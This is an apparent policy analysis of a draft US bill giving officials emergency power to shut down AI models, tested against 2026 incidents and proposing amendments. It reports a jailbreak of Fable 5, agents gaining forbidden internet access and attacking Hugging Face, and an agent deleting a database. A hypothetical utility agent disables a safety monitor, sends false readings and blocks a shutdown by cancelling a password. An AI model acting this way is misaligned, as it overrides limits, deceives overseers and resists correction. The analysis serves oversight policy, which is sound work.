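The draft's wording fits the June case less well. Commerce acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, and the draft's list doesn't include jailbreaks. Nobody had told the models to shut down, so they had no shutdown instruction to sabotage. The Amazon report concerned what Fable 5 would do for a user, not anything it had hidden from a monitor. The model had caused no deaths and nothing close to $100 million in damage. It did what the researchers wanted, so the incident was not really a loss of control.

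A determined Secretary could still try to use the loss-of-control category. Anthropic had not intended Fable 5 to help people past its guardrails, and the draft doesn't define "operator", so it is unclear whether the user's intentions count. If only the developer's intentions count, almost any successful jailbreak could qualify.

But the testing exclusion could again prevent coverage, because the Amazon researchers were deliberately probing the model for weaknesses and the draft does not limit the exclusion to a developer's own tests. There was no reported jailbreak of Mythos 5.

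The June order prompted Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The bill would set rules, but for a different kind of event.

The draft comes closest to covering the Fable 5 case in its list of abilities that a company must maintain, which includes blocking a risky "use pattern", including one that might breach the terms of service. The Amazon technique was arguably such a pattern, and Anthropic's new filter was designed to block it. However, the company would only have to be able to block the pattern, and the Secretary could not require it to do so unless a covered incident had occurred.

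### "Has occurred" and "credible risk"

In the draft before the U.S. Congress, the emergency power applies only after an incident "has occurred". The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rule on what companies must be able to do. A Secretary might try to write a rule that required companies to use those measures whenever they saw a credible risk. Companies would answer that this part of the bill only lets the Secretary require them to be able to take the measures.

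Lieu has twice described a broader power than the bill contains. In a CNBC interview on 6 August, which his office reposted, he spoke of shutting down a finished model that "might have" a catastrophic risk or some other flaw. In his op-ed eight days later, he wrote that the Secretary could act against a model "that poses a catastrophic risk". Some of the bill's supporters made the same mistake in July. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI came closer to the bill's text when he wrote of an order "when a serious incident occurs", although the bill does not require the incident to be serious.

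The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the draft. The power is narrower than Lieu describes because officials can't act on a grave danger until it has produced an incident. It is also broader, because they can act when a model conceals something, even if the concealment is harmless and the model threatens nobody.

These differences partly cancel out. Many disasters would probably begin with smaller misbehavior, such as a model hiding what it was doing, and the Secretary could act on that. But if a model reliably helped thousands of strangers with hacking and otherwise behaved well, the Secretary would have no grounds for an order until someone used it to do enormous damage.

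### A case that plainly qualifies

In a hypothetical case, a company has sold access to a large model for two years and earned $3 billion from it last year. An electric utility uses an agent built on the model to schedule repairs. The utility has told the agent to minimize interruptions and never to touch the safety monitor, which pauses the agent's work when a line is overloaded. The agent disables the monitor and sends the control room false readings to hide what it has done. When a technician notices and tells the agent to shut down, it cancels the technician's password.

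Nobody has been hurt, but the agent has concealed an action from a monitor, disobeyed an instruction in critical infrastructure and interfered with a shutdown, all during real use rather than a test. The Secretary could order the developer to suspend the utility's account or, if other customers' agents were doing the same thing, to stop the model everywhere. The Secretary could act before receiving the developer's report, which might not arrive for 15 days.

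The same behavior could have appeared a month earlier, on a simulated power grid in the developer's laboratory. If the developer saw the agent disable the monitor, decided that the problem was rare and released the model anyway, no covered incident would have occurred. The developer would therefore have nothing to report, and the Secretary would have no incident to act on.

Most of the cases Lieu cited in August also happened in laboratory settings. He wrote that the Anthropic and Meta models had broken into other systems "during testing". The example in his op-ed that best fits the bill's terms is the agent that deleted a software company's database in April. That agent was doing real work and reported that it had broken its instructions. If it ran on a covered company's model, the deletion could well have counted as a covered incident.

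### What would have been different anyway

The duty to keep a means of shutdown would have changed little in either case, because both companies already had one. OpenAI's failure was one of judgment. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents in a hacking evaluation. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. CISA's standards could cover such decisions, including who may halt an internal test and after what sort of alarm, but they would be voluntary.

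The reporting duty might have mattered more. An OpenAI team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. If that counted as a covered incident, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. This is the best argument that the bill could have helped, but the model was still in training and may not yet have been covered, and OpenAI might not have recognized what its team had seen as reportable.

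Homeland Security would also have gained the power to demand documents and testimony. The draft doesn't make that power depend on a covered incident, so officials could have used it to find out whether one had occurred. Outside investigators worked within a period that OpenAI had chosen, but a subpoena would not have been limited to those dates.

The yearly rules are the most relevant part for Anthropic because the Secretary could use them to bring new models with strong hacking abilities under the act from the day of their release. An agency rule might therefore settle whether unreleased or brand-new models count, but only Congress could change the testing exclusion or the words "has occurred". Roll Call reported that CISA would also decide which security incidents the bill covers, but the draft gives it no such authority.

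### How Congress could close the gaps

Neither sponsor appears to have answered the criticism of the testing exclusion, and Lieu did not mention it in his August op-ed. Broadband Breakfast raised it again in late November, when the bill was still in committee. In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy has a separate kill switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. In September he asked to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, but the request failed, as reported in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

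Changes along these lines would bring the House bill closer to its sponsors' description of it:

| Gap | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Attacks that begin in a test | End the exclusion once a model affects an outside system or person without consent |
| Unreleased models | Cover every model above the computing threshold that a covered company develops or operates, and count all its AI revenue |
| Danger before an incident | Allow an order on strong evidence that deaths or damage at the draft's thresholds are imminent |
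| Broken guardrails | Add a category for an unrepaired jailbreak that makes harm on that scale likely |

The change to the testing exclusion would probably bring the most benefit for the least burden. HotHardware defended the exclusion by arguing that nobody wants to punish companies for stress-testing their own models, and a company might indeed test less aggressively if an accident in the laboratory could take its public product offline. Congress could mostly avoid that problem by requiring a report on any attack that escapes a test, while limiting an emergency order to the test itself. There would be little paperwork, since Anthropic found only six such runs among 141,006. For the European rules, LawAI suggests a "safe harbor", as in aviation, that protects companies from sanctions when they report.

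A shorter deadline would help too. Even without the exclusion, the 15-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's alert of 27 June, would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. LawAI wants California to require an update within 24 hours when a risk substantially exceeds the level a company last reported. A deadline that short would produce more false alarms, and CISA would need staff to read the reports.

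Covering unreleased models would involve the government more in companies' research. Companies would have to plan a shutdown for each large experiment, and the government would hold more secrets worth stealing. But an order to stop a research model would not cut off any hospitals. LawAI recommends a similar change to California's reporting law, to cover a developer's models "whether released, internal, or still in training". The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a bill that would go much further, with an agency to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle".

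Letting officials act before an incident is riskier. If Congress extended the emergency power to any "credible risk of a covered incident", the Secretary could probably order almost any frontier model shut down, because concealment alone is a covered incident and few developers could rule it out. Limiting the power to cases of imminent death or damage would prevent that, but officials would still have to predict the harm, perhaps from secret evidence. Shutdowns would also disrupt customers, and TechRepublic already advises businesses to work out which tasks they could move to another provider if a federal order cut off their model. A CyberScoop op-ed's argument that mandatory kill switches threaten critical infrastructure would also be stronger if officials had more grounds for using them.

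A rule on guardrails would be the hardest to write. Testers broke through some of Fable 5's guardrails within hours, so a loose definition would give the Secretary power over nearly every model. A strict one would probably exclude the Amazon jailbreak, which by most accounts added little to what attackers could already do. Researchers might also stop reporting jailbreaks if they could lose a tool they use for defense as a result. Lieu's planned testing bill is a better place for such a rule, because a developer that finds a weak filter before release can fix it without cutting off anyone's access.
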